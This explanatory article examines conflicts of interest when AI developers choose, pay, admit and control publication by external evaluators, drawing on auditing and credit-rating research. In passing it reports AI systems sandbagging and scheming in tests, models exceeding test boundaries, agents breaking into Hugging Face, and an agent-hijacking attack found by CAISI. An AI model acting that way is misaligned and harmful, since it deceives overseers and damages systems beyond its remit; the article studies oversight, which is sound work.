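# Conflicts of interest in choosing external AI auditors and evaluators

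## What is an external AI evaluation, and when is there a conflict of interest?

An external AI evaluation is an examination of an AI model, or of the company that trains it (the developer), by people who do not work for that company. A model is the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work, according to one estimate that NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and developers increasingly rely on them. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. But a developer usually picks its own evaluators, decides what they may see, and sometimes pays them. Readers of a reassuring report therefore often cannot tell whether it reflects a safe model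 or the evaluator's ties to the developer.

### What evaluators do

Some evaluators measure what a model can do by giving it questions or tasks and scoring the results. SecureBio, a non-profit, tests models' knowledge of virology this way. METR, another non-profit, gives software tasks to AI agents (models that work on a computer over many steps) and measures how long a task they can finish. If a model turns out to be good at hacking or biology, the developer may train it to refuse certain requests. Testing a model that refuses shows little about what it could do if someone got round the refusals, so evaluators often ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that the worst thing an evaluator finds sets only a lower limit on the harm a model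 could do. Even with a helpful-only version, a more skilled tester, or the same tester with more time, might find worse.

Other tests check whether a model lies, goes beyond its task, or deliberately does badly in a test to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The evaluator sets up a scenario and watches what the model does. Where the developer allows it, the evaluator also reads the model's chain of thought, the working notes it generates before answering. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it gave several organisations this access for GPT-5, and that the access let them identify sandbagging or scheming (the covert pursuit of some other goal) that they might have missed if they had seen only the answers.

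The last kind of work is checking a company's claims about its own safety. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, it trained the model further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to learn how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that. OpenAI instead showed outside assessors its methods and results over several weeks, adopted some of their recommendations, and published its reasons for rejecting others. Evaluators can also check documents. METR, for example, once read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document to tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

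### Insiders, contractors and third parties

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Their staff know the model best and have full access to it, but they also work to a launch date, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

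A developer can also hire outside experts to help with its own evaluations, while still drawing the conclusions itself. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, calls this supplementation. A biosecurity specialist may design a test that the company lacks the knowledge to design, or extra staff may help in a busy period. OpenAI, for example, had a panel of experts try their own biology scenarios on GPT-5 and fill in surveys about how much the model would help a novice.

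In a third-party assessment, the outside assessor reaches the conclusion. It may rerun or review the developer's tests, or test the same safety claim with its own methods. This differs from contracting in who frames the question and who owns the answer. A fee doesn't distinguish the two, since a third party may also be paid, and neither does the label. For example, OpenAI calls the assessor "Supplier" in the contract excerpts it has published for its third-party assessors.

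The words "evaluator" and "auditor" also overlap. An external evaluator is any outside body that tests a developer's models or checks its safety claims. An auditor, in the stricter sense used in accounting, checks a firm's conduct or claims against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluation organisations, draw a similar distinction. They define evaluation as measuring something, verification as confirming a particular claim, and an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party that assures others that the claims are accurate or that the company meets the standard. At the start of 2026 they judged that auditing of leading AI developers, in their full sense, did not yet exist, though they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as an early example of its lowest grade. Everyday usage is looser. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep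 up with frontier AI development?*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, uses "auditor" for outside evaluators generally and notes that no standard exists for a rigorous audit.

### Why outsiders depend on the findings

Most people who rely on an AI model cannot check it themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's abilities as a credence good, economists' term for something whose quality the buyer cannot readily judge even after using it. A car owner, for example, may not be able to tell whether the brakes needed replacing, even after the mechanic has replaced them. Buyers of AI models rely on test scores instead. Regulators are little better placed, because they too work from published scores, incident reports and the press.

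Anyone can test an AI product once it is on sale, and academics do, but much of the evidence about danger is not available to the public. A developer may use its most capable systems only in-house, and it may withhold details of dangers such as a biological threat scenario because publishing them would help people who want to cause harm. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public with the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report tests of its abilities and risks. Readers of a system card usually cannot see how the testers got their results, or whether anyone softened or left out a bad one.

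### Conflict of interest, bias and random error

A careful definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long taken money from drug companies. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. For an AI evaluator, the primary interest is an accurate finding. The secondary interest might be a fee, continued access to new models, a career, or a friendship. There is usually nothing wrong with wanting these things. The conflict exists whether or not they influence the evaluator's judgement, so pointing it out is not an accusation of dishonesty.

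Bias shifts findings systematically in one direction. Random error raises some results and lowers others, and tends to average out over many tests. Any of the three can occur alone. Suppose a model would succeed at 40 per cent of all the hacking tasks one might set it, and three evaluators each test it three times.

- Evaluator A takes a fee from the developer. It works carefully, sets 2,000 tasks each time, and gets 39, 41 and 40 per cent. It has a conflict of interest, no bias and very little random error.
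- Evaluator B has no tie to the developer. It also sets 2,000 tasks each time, but its clumsy instructions get less out of the model than the model can do, and it gets 30, 31 and 29. It has a bias and no conflict.
- Evaluator C has no tie either, and its instructions are good, but it sets only 20 tasks each time. It gets 25, 55 and 40. The average is right and any single result may be far off. That is random error and nothing else.

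Evaluators often publish only one result. A reader who sees "30 per cent" from A, B or C cannot tell whether bias or chance produced it, even knowing that A took a fee. An error that favours the developer makes the score too low in a test of dangerous abilities and too high in a test of usefulness. A conflict of interest can also work against the developer. For example, an evaluator whose donors gave money because they expect AI to be dangerous has a reason to find danger.

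Both kinds of error are common in AI testing even when no one has a motive to distort the results. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same model can give different answers to the same question, and that small changes in wording can shift a score. Krywko describes an example of tilt from experiments at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab. Researchers there kept the tasks the same and changed only who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to be an AI company's employee. Even an honest tester may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does if the model recognises the tester as an insider.

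Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. According to the National Academies' chapter, a secondary interest is more likely to influence someone when it is more valuable, when the relationship is longer and closer, and when the person has more discretion. Discretion matters a great deal in AI evaluation because there are few standard methods. Evaluators largely choose the tasks, instructions, scoring and threshold for concern themselves, which leaves them more room to shade a result than a standard method would. The harm is more serious when many people rely on the finding and nobody reviews it.

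### Independence in fact and in appearance

An evaluator is independent in fact if only the evidence shapes its findings. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew all its ties would have no reason to doubt this. Evaluator A in the example is independent in fact but not in appearance. Another evaluator might have no visible tie to a developer, but its lead researcher's private hope of a job there could influence its findings.

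The National Academies' chapter rejects an argument made by doctors, which could also be made for AI evaluators, that only independence in fact matters and that critics should judge experts by their results. Most people who depend on an expert's judgement cannot assess it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Motives are even harder to establish, partly because influence can work on people who are unaware of it, so an evaluator could sincerely report that nobody had pressured it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, worries for this reason about evaluators who work inside a developer. They get a desk and a badge, go to the Friday drinks, and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends.

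The same chapter objects to rules that distinguish "perceived" conflicts from "actual" ones. The distinction suggests that no conflict exists until someone's judgement has been corrupted, which is already misconduct. It also lets uninformed people accuse someone of a conflict over any connection, even a harmless one. The test therefore refers to a *reasonable* outsider, who knows the facts and has some reason, from past experience, to think that a given tie sways people.

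### Four decisions that a developer can make

A developer can influence an outside assessment, honestly or otherwise, through four decisions: which evaluator to choose, whether and how to pay them, what access to give them, and what they may publish.

Choosing an evaluator includes deciding whom to invite, for which model, and whether to invite them again. Developers have legitimate reasons to be selective, since few organisations have the skill and fewer can keep dangerous material secure. But outsiders seldom learn whom a developer passed over, and Brundage and colleagues found that some system cards do not name the evaluators who took part. A developer that can choose freely can also shop around by approaching several evaluators and using the most favourable one.

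Companies can pay evaluators with fees or free use of their models. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors one or the other, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues think that rule is necessary but not sufficient, because an evaluator may still suspect that the next contract depends on this year's findings. An evaluator that refuses fees can also still have ties to AI companies. METR, for example, accepts no funding from them but makes heavy use of free access to their models.

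An evaluator's access depends on what it can see, whom it can talk to and how much time it has. Brundage and colleagues call access black-box when the evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, grey-box when it can also see some of the model's workings, such as the chain of thought, and white-box when it can inspect the model's weights, the numbers set by training. These categories don't cover access to helpful-only versions, training records, internal documents or staff. Chiodo argues that without conversations with staff, a million documents are as useless as none. NPR found that SecureBio had four working days with one OpenAI model before its release, although a standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that at least 20 are often necessary. Limited access can make a model look safer than it is, even when the evaluator has no conflict of interest, because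 evaluators with less access are likely to find fewer problems.

A developer that controls publication can bias the reported results after the evaluator has reached its conclusions. OpenAI reviews and approves its assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and its contract excerpts treat work done with unreleased models as confidential. If evaluator C had run its three small tests for a developer with the power to approve publications, and the developer had cleared only the 25 per cent result, readers would get a biased figure even though the evaluator was unbiased. To prevent this, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators be placed inside AI companies with a right to publish. He wrote that Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding because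 it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that she expected redaction decisions to be political and commercial anyway.

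## Who chooses, pays and admits AI evaluators today?

Developers make most of the four decisions. They choose their evaluators and decide what each may see, and until the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic usually approved what evaluators published about their unreleased work. Payment varies more. Some evaluators take developers' fees, others rely on donations, and taxes fund government institutes. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on how to set up licensed evaluators, the leading companies now both choose and pay for their own evaluations. The claim about payment is only partly right, because some evaluators, including METR, refuse developers' fees.

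### How much outside evaluation there is

Developers decide whether to have an external evaluator at all before they choose one. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI brings in independent testers if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety policies against a list of criteria, gave OpenAI's policy 25 per cent on having third parties replicate its tests. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release.

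The best count of the resulting evaluations comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The researchers traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations they mapped, 68 per cent were internal. The other 166 or so, a little over two per system card, came from outsiders, and the same outsiders recur across different developers' cards.

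External AI evaluators get their funding from a small set of donors, companies and governments. Because the field is so small, a few funders would dominate even if money were allocated at random, so researchers compared the actual funding with a random allocation. The actual funding was significantly more concentrated. Some evaluators received money from developers whose models they had helped to test.

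Public records can give only a minimum for how often that happens. The researchers could trace only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, and a modest fee or a grant of free computing may never be made public. Their count also starts from documents that developers write, so it would miss a test that a developer commissioned but left out of the system card because it disliked the result.

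### Donors, fees and taxes

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, asked developers which organisations had tested their models before release. For its model o3, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, two research groups (METR and Apollo Research) and Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular. These testers had quite different sources of income, but OpenAI had let them all test the model.

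METR is the best-known evaluator that works at developers' invitation and is funded by donors. Because it refuses fees, METR can choose its own methods, but it does not control access or publication. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR disclosed at the top of its report that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Lawyers have reason to check a report for secrets, but communications staff protect the company's reputation, which is the interest most likely to bias a safety report.

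METR has tried to loosen one of these constraints, the launch date. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies rather than any single product, and METR designed the assessment to recur at intervals regardless of model releases. The participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each participant and got its approval for any non-public information to be disclosed before writing the public version. Developers still decided whether to take part, and even an evaluator that funds its own work needs them to grant access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators.

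An assessor that accepts OpenAI's fees is paid by the company that also makes the other three decisions. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published are stricter than its general description of them suggests. Confidential information includes the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement, so an assessor who found the terms too restrictive would apparently need OpenAI's permission to disclose them publicly. In one excerpt, confidentiality lapses after two years, except for trade secrets.

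Testing companies such as Irregular are in a similar position, and they also face pressure to find customers. They sometimes test models' hacking skills with the safeguards lowered. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of such tests, partly because of how the tests were configured. It is mildly encouraging that the partners reported the incidents, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't reveal what either partner would have been free to publish alone.

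Government institutes do not depend on developers for payment. The main two, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), answer to governments with interests of their own. These institutes can find serious faults. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI described giving CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown security holes. The team first thought them useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session.

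But CAISI took part under a voluntary agreement, which OpenAI could have declined to sign. A developer that disliked an institute's findings could decline next time. The institutes' work also isn't funded entirely by public money. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, says both governments' institutes used tests that its grants had helped pay for, including METR's software tasks, when they examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The concentration of funders that the ICML researchers found therefore extends beyond evaluators' salaries to the tests they use.

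### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to use embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company for weeks or months with access like an employee's. Dario Amodei made Anthropic's pledge in an essay on 12 September, and six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, and that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation. It conceded that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation. For now Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, although it thinks the money should come from pooled or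 government sources in the long term.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture to supply embedded safety evaluators was odd for a company trying to prove its openness to independent scrutiny, because the two already did business together. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* lists a multiyear partnership under which 30,000 people were to train on Claude, and a security product that runs on Claude. Earlier in 2026, Accenture had also projected that its work with key AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would more than double in the coming year. On the day the arrangement was announced, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, its pay should not depend on its findings, and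 it should have no other significant commercial business with them. Accenture does not meet the last condition.

That objection applies less to the second partner, METR. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. METR had been discussing using its own funds for the work. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

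Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports under these terms. It can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both previously sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

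Not every evaluator gets METR's terms. Anthropic has three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, is here.
- Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public.
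- The top tier adds employee-like access. In October METR was alone in it.

Anthropic says an evaluator of advanced models needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. SecureBio lacks one of these, and Anthropic has said only that it will consider widening SecureBio's rights after the current review. Anthropic has compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair on access, but banks do not choose their examiners, whereas Anthropic decides who enters which tier.

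Anthropic used its redaction rights differently in two METR reports from the same autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any passage, but Anthropic redacted nothing. In response to its comments, METR made minor wording changes and improved a point of method, but changed none of its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from this report. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

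The difference probably arises because the earlier review drew on a single internal document, while the later assessment used unreleased models' scores and interviews with researchers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, evaluators with deeper access learn more of what a developer has good reason to hide from its rivals, and everyone else has to take more of the conclusion on trust.

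McCandlish also said that this assessment began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. So as of the start of December 2026, the only team Anthropic has announced under the pledge is a METR team of six. Accenture was also supposed to get employee-like access, but in October Anthropic said that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

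### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge the same day. OpenAI had only a short record of hosting outside investigators. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI let in two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

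On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for what it called a first phase. The table lists the terms the parties have made public.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
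| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its priorities within that run; a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Embedded researchers whose main audience is OpenAI's own staff; some findings to be public |

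Apollo's rules on publication are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens the report. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, and no log that Apollo can see confirmed it, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report. Readers would learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

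Neither Mother Jones nor ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports what, if anything, OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Goodfire's role looks "a lot like" contract work. He also notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. This could suggest that Goodfire is independent, or it could show how much a good relationship with OpenAI might be worth.

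Critics mainly complain that these arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. The engagements are short, the assessors cannot read staff messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. In many cases it also approves each member of the assessor's team. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz regards as an embedded evaluator's primary job. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's scope was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why these talks were happening, given Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

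In reply, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships and help establish some. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for making statements about things they learn informally. In its announcement, the company stressed that assessors would see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and presented the work as support for its commitments under the White House accord.

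The reply is a fair defence of starting small, but it explains less about why OpenAI started smaller than it had promised. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards a month earlier and still gave METR a desk, a computer and wide freedom to talk to staff. Security does not obviously explain the difference either, since source code is at least as sensitive as most office conversation. The two companies are closer on publication. Both have given up, at least for their most trusted assessors, the right to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI has not given up this right in every case, and Transluce's silence on internal-only models is a reminder of that.

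### What current rules require

No law or agreement has made either company do much more than it chose to. Under the White House accord of September 2026, each signatory agrees to "partner with" an outside evaluator, who will assess whether the company's safety controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. That wording, quoted at length in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, lets each company choose its own evaluator. The evaluator's reports go to an independent committee of the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing. The companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. The signatories said it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

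The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that do not sign it can show compliance by other means. Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, evaluate their riskiest models. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. Because signing is voluntary, NPR could describe outside evaluation in Europe as a recommendation, although *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists the Code among regulatory requirements. In either case, the developer finds and appoints the evaluator.

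California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A developer that used none could comply by saying so, which would at least make their absence public. The law does not govern who picks the evaluator, who pays, or whether the evaluator has other business with the developer.

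A newer Illinois measure, SB 315, repeats California's disclosure rule and adds an audit requirement. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, large developers must "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit. The developer therefore hires the auditor, who examines whether it complies with the measure's own requirements. This is a narrower task than testing how dangerous its models are.

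## How can choosing or paying an evaluator bias its findings?

Company auditors and credit rating agencies have worked under a similar arrangement for decades. A company listed on an American stock exchange must have an outside auditor check its accounts, and it hires and pays that auditor itself. Rating agencies such as Moody's grade bonds by the risk that the borrower will fail to repay, and since the 1970s the borrower, known as the issuer, has usually paid for the grade. Economists and psychologists have described several ways in which the assessed firm could bias the findings, only one of which requires the assessor to bias its report deliberately. AI developers could influence their evaluators in the same ways.

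### Repeat business

An evaluator that hopes to work for a developer again has a reason to please it. DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) gives the standard account of this incentive in auditing. An auditor that already knows a client's books can do next year's audit more cheaply than a newcomer could, so it earns a profit that it would lose if the client left. The client can therefore put pressure on the auditor by threatening to leave.

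The temptation comes down to four quantities. Let V be the value of the future work, D the amount by which a slanted report raises the evaluator's chance of getting it, p the chance that somebody exposes the slant, and L the loss if they do. Slanting pays when

D × V > p × L

Suppose the future work is worth $2 million, a slanted report raises the chance of another contract by 30 percentage points (D = 0.3), and exposure would cost $10 million. Slanting then brings an expected gain of $600,000. The expected loss is $500,000 if the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, and $1 million if it is 10 per cent. Slanting is therefore profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 6 per cent.

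DeAngelo used this kind of reasoning to argue that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones, because a firm that slants one client's audit puts its income from all its other clients at risk. In the example, suppose that every other client is also worth $2 million and that exposure would drive them all away. At a 5 per cent chance of exposure, each of them adds $100,000 to the expected loss, so the evaluator needs more than six other clients before honesty is more profitable than slanting. Executives of six companies signed the September 2026 promise to use outside evaluators. An evaluator that worked for all six would have five other clients to lose, worth $10 million in total, and slanting would still pay. The numbers are invented, and a real evaluator may also have donors or government customers to lose, but DeAngelo's safeguard offers little protection in a market with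 so few buyers.

The value of future work includes other services as well as further assessments. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reports that by 1999 the major accounting firms made 70 per cent of their profits from services other than auditing. Such a firm could lose far more than an audit fee by annoying a client, which is why Accenture's other dealings with Anthropic matter. Moore and colleagues add that a partner's career may depend on one account even when the firm could easily do without it. For that partner, V is large and L is small, whatever their values are for the firm. The same would be true of an evaluator's employee who hoped for a job at the developer.

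V can also consist of access, which even METR needs. Donors and recruits may value an evaluator largely for its access. D could be large too, because a developer usually has no duty to invite an evaluator back. The chance of exposure is probably small while only one or two outsiders have seen a helpful-only model. It rises after release, when anyone can test the public version and may find what the evaluator left out.

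Studies cited by Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) found that auditors reported *more* conservatively when a client was large relative to the local office. This is evidence against the simplest prediction from the inequality, that assessors go easiest on their biggest clients. A likely reason is that the auditor's potential loss also grows with the client, since the collapse of a big company attracts more lawsuits and press.

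### Shopping for a favourable result

A developer can get a flattering result from honest evaluators by asking several and publishing only the result it likes best. In a 2009 model of this problem in credit ratings, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp assume that every agency's forecast is unbiased. The forecasts still differ because each contains some random error, and an issuer that can choose among them will tend to choose one whose error is in its favour.

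Publishing only the most favorable of several results overstates the truth by more when the random errors are larger. Suppose the evaluators' errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, a measure of how far results typically fall from the truth. Two such results differ by about 1.13s on average, and their midpoint is right on average, so the more favorable one overstates the truth by half that difference, or about 0.56s. The most favorable of three overstates it by about 0.85s on average, and the most favorable of five by about 1.16s.

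Evaluator C, in the earlier example, gave only 20 hacking tasks to a model that could do 40 per cent of such tasks. With so few, s is about 11 percentage points. A developer that commissioned three such tests and published only the lowest score could expect to report about 31 per cent. If each test had 2,000 tasks, s would be about 1.1 points, and publishing the lowest score would lower the reported result by less than one point.

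A developer gains less from shopping among evaluators that use the same test material, because shared errors move all their results together. If half the variance in their errors comes from a common source, such as a shared task set, the expected gain from picking the best of three results falls from 0.85s to about 0.60s. The common error remains, and may or may not favour the developer.

Skreta and Veldkamp wanted to explain why credit ratings became inflated when they did. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, yet upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. They attribute the inflation to securities becoming more complex. Honest forecasts of a complex security differ more, so issuers gain more by shopping among them. AI evaluation has few standard methods, so it seems to resemble the rating of complex securities.

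Having more evaluators does not necessarily help. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which the issuer sees a rating before deciding whether to pay for its publication, as was then usual. Suppose that each rater recognises a bad investment 80 per cent of the time. With one rater, a bad investment gets a good rating 20 per cent of the time. With two independent raters, at least one gives it a good rating 36 per cent of the time, and the issuer can publish only that rating. In the model, a market with two honest raters works less well than a market with one if enough investors take ratings at face value.

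Careful investors could correct for this by treating a missing rating as bad news, but only if they know it is missing. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, who acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal without getting the job. Readers of an AI company's system card have the same problem, and a developer can leave out a result even if it pays every evaluator a flat fee.

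### Choosing a lenient evaluator

A developer that knows evaluators' records can choose a favourable one before it has any results. If it wanted a low score for hacking, it could invite evaluator B from the earlier example, whose clumsy instructions produced about 30 per cent every time. It would not have to pay B or hint at the result it wanted, and B's staff could be honest and believe in their method.

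More testing would remove the bias from shopping for a favorable result, but not the bias from choosing an evaluator whose method consistently gives low scores. Suppose five evaluators' methods give persistently different answers, with a standard deviation of 4 points between them and a correct average. The lowest of the five will be about 4.7 points too low on average, however many tasks it sets. Banning fees would not remove this bias either.

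A developer might favor lenient evaluators without meaning to. It may remember one evaluator as constructive and another as difficult, and invite the constructive one again. Moore and colleagues note that companies become more likely to change auditors after a critical report. If developers behave likewise, strict evaluators will lose work and lenient ones will grow, so the field will become more lenient even if no evaluator changes its methods. An evaluator that notices this pattern may also want to signal that it is easy to work with. Moore and colleagues suggest that an audit firm may do this by offering a discount.

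### Limiting what an evaluator can examine

An evaluator with little time to test a model may miss problems that it would otherwise report. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw and an evaluator has a 5 per cent chance of finding it on any one working day. The evaluator would have about a 19 per cent chance of finding it in four days, the time SecureBio had with one OpenAI model, and a 64 per cent chance in the 20 days that a standard for evaluators suggests. The report on the shorter test could be entirely accurate and still leave its readers too confident that the model is safe.

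Limits on subject matter work in the same way. If a developer allows tests for biological weapons knowledge but not tests of its internal monitoring, the evaluation will not reveal problems with the monitoring. Accountants have a partial remedy. When the scope of an audit is materially limited, they can disclose this to readers in a "qualified" opinion. METR did something similar in its report on Anthropic's research, but it had negotiated the right to do so. AI evaluators have no standard form of opinion that requires such disclosure.

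A client that learns the result early may be able to change what is being evaluated. In an extension of their model, Bolton and colleagues let an issuer whose bond is heading for a bad rating split it into a safer part and a riskier part. The issuer makes the safer part just safe enough for the good rating and sells that part. Similarly, a developer that saw an evaluator's findings before launch could add a safeguard that blocked the particular attacks the evaluator had tried. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the model had become safer in general or only better at passing that test.

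### Unconscious bias

The inequality for repeat business describes someone who weighs the gain from slanting a finding against the risk. Moore and colleagues, who study judgement in organisations, think that few auditors do this. They argue that most professionals do not notice the pressures that build up on them to reach the convenient conclusion, a process they call moral seduction. Psychologists have found that people with a stake in a question look for evidence on their own side and criticise the rest. When two opposing sides see the same information, each tends to interpret it in its own favour. A superficial connection to one side is enough to produce this bias, and professional auditors show it too.

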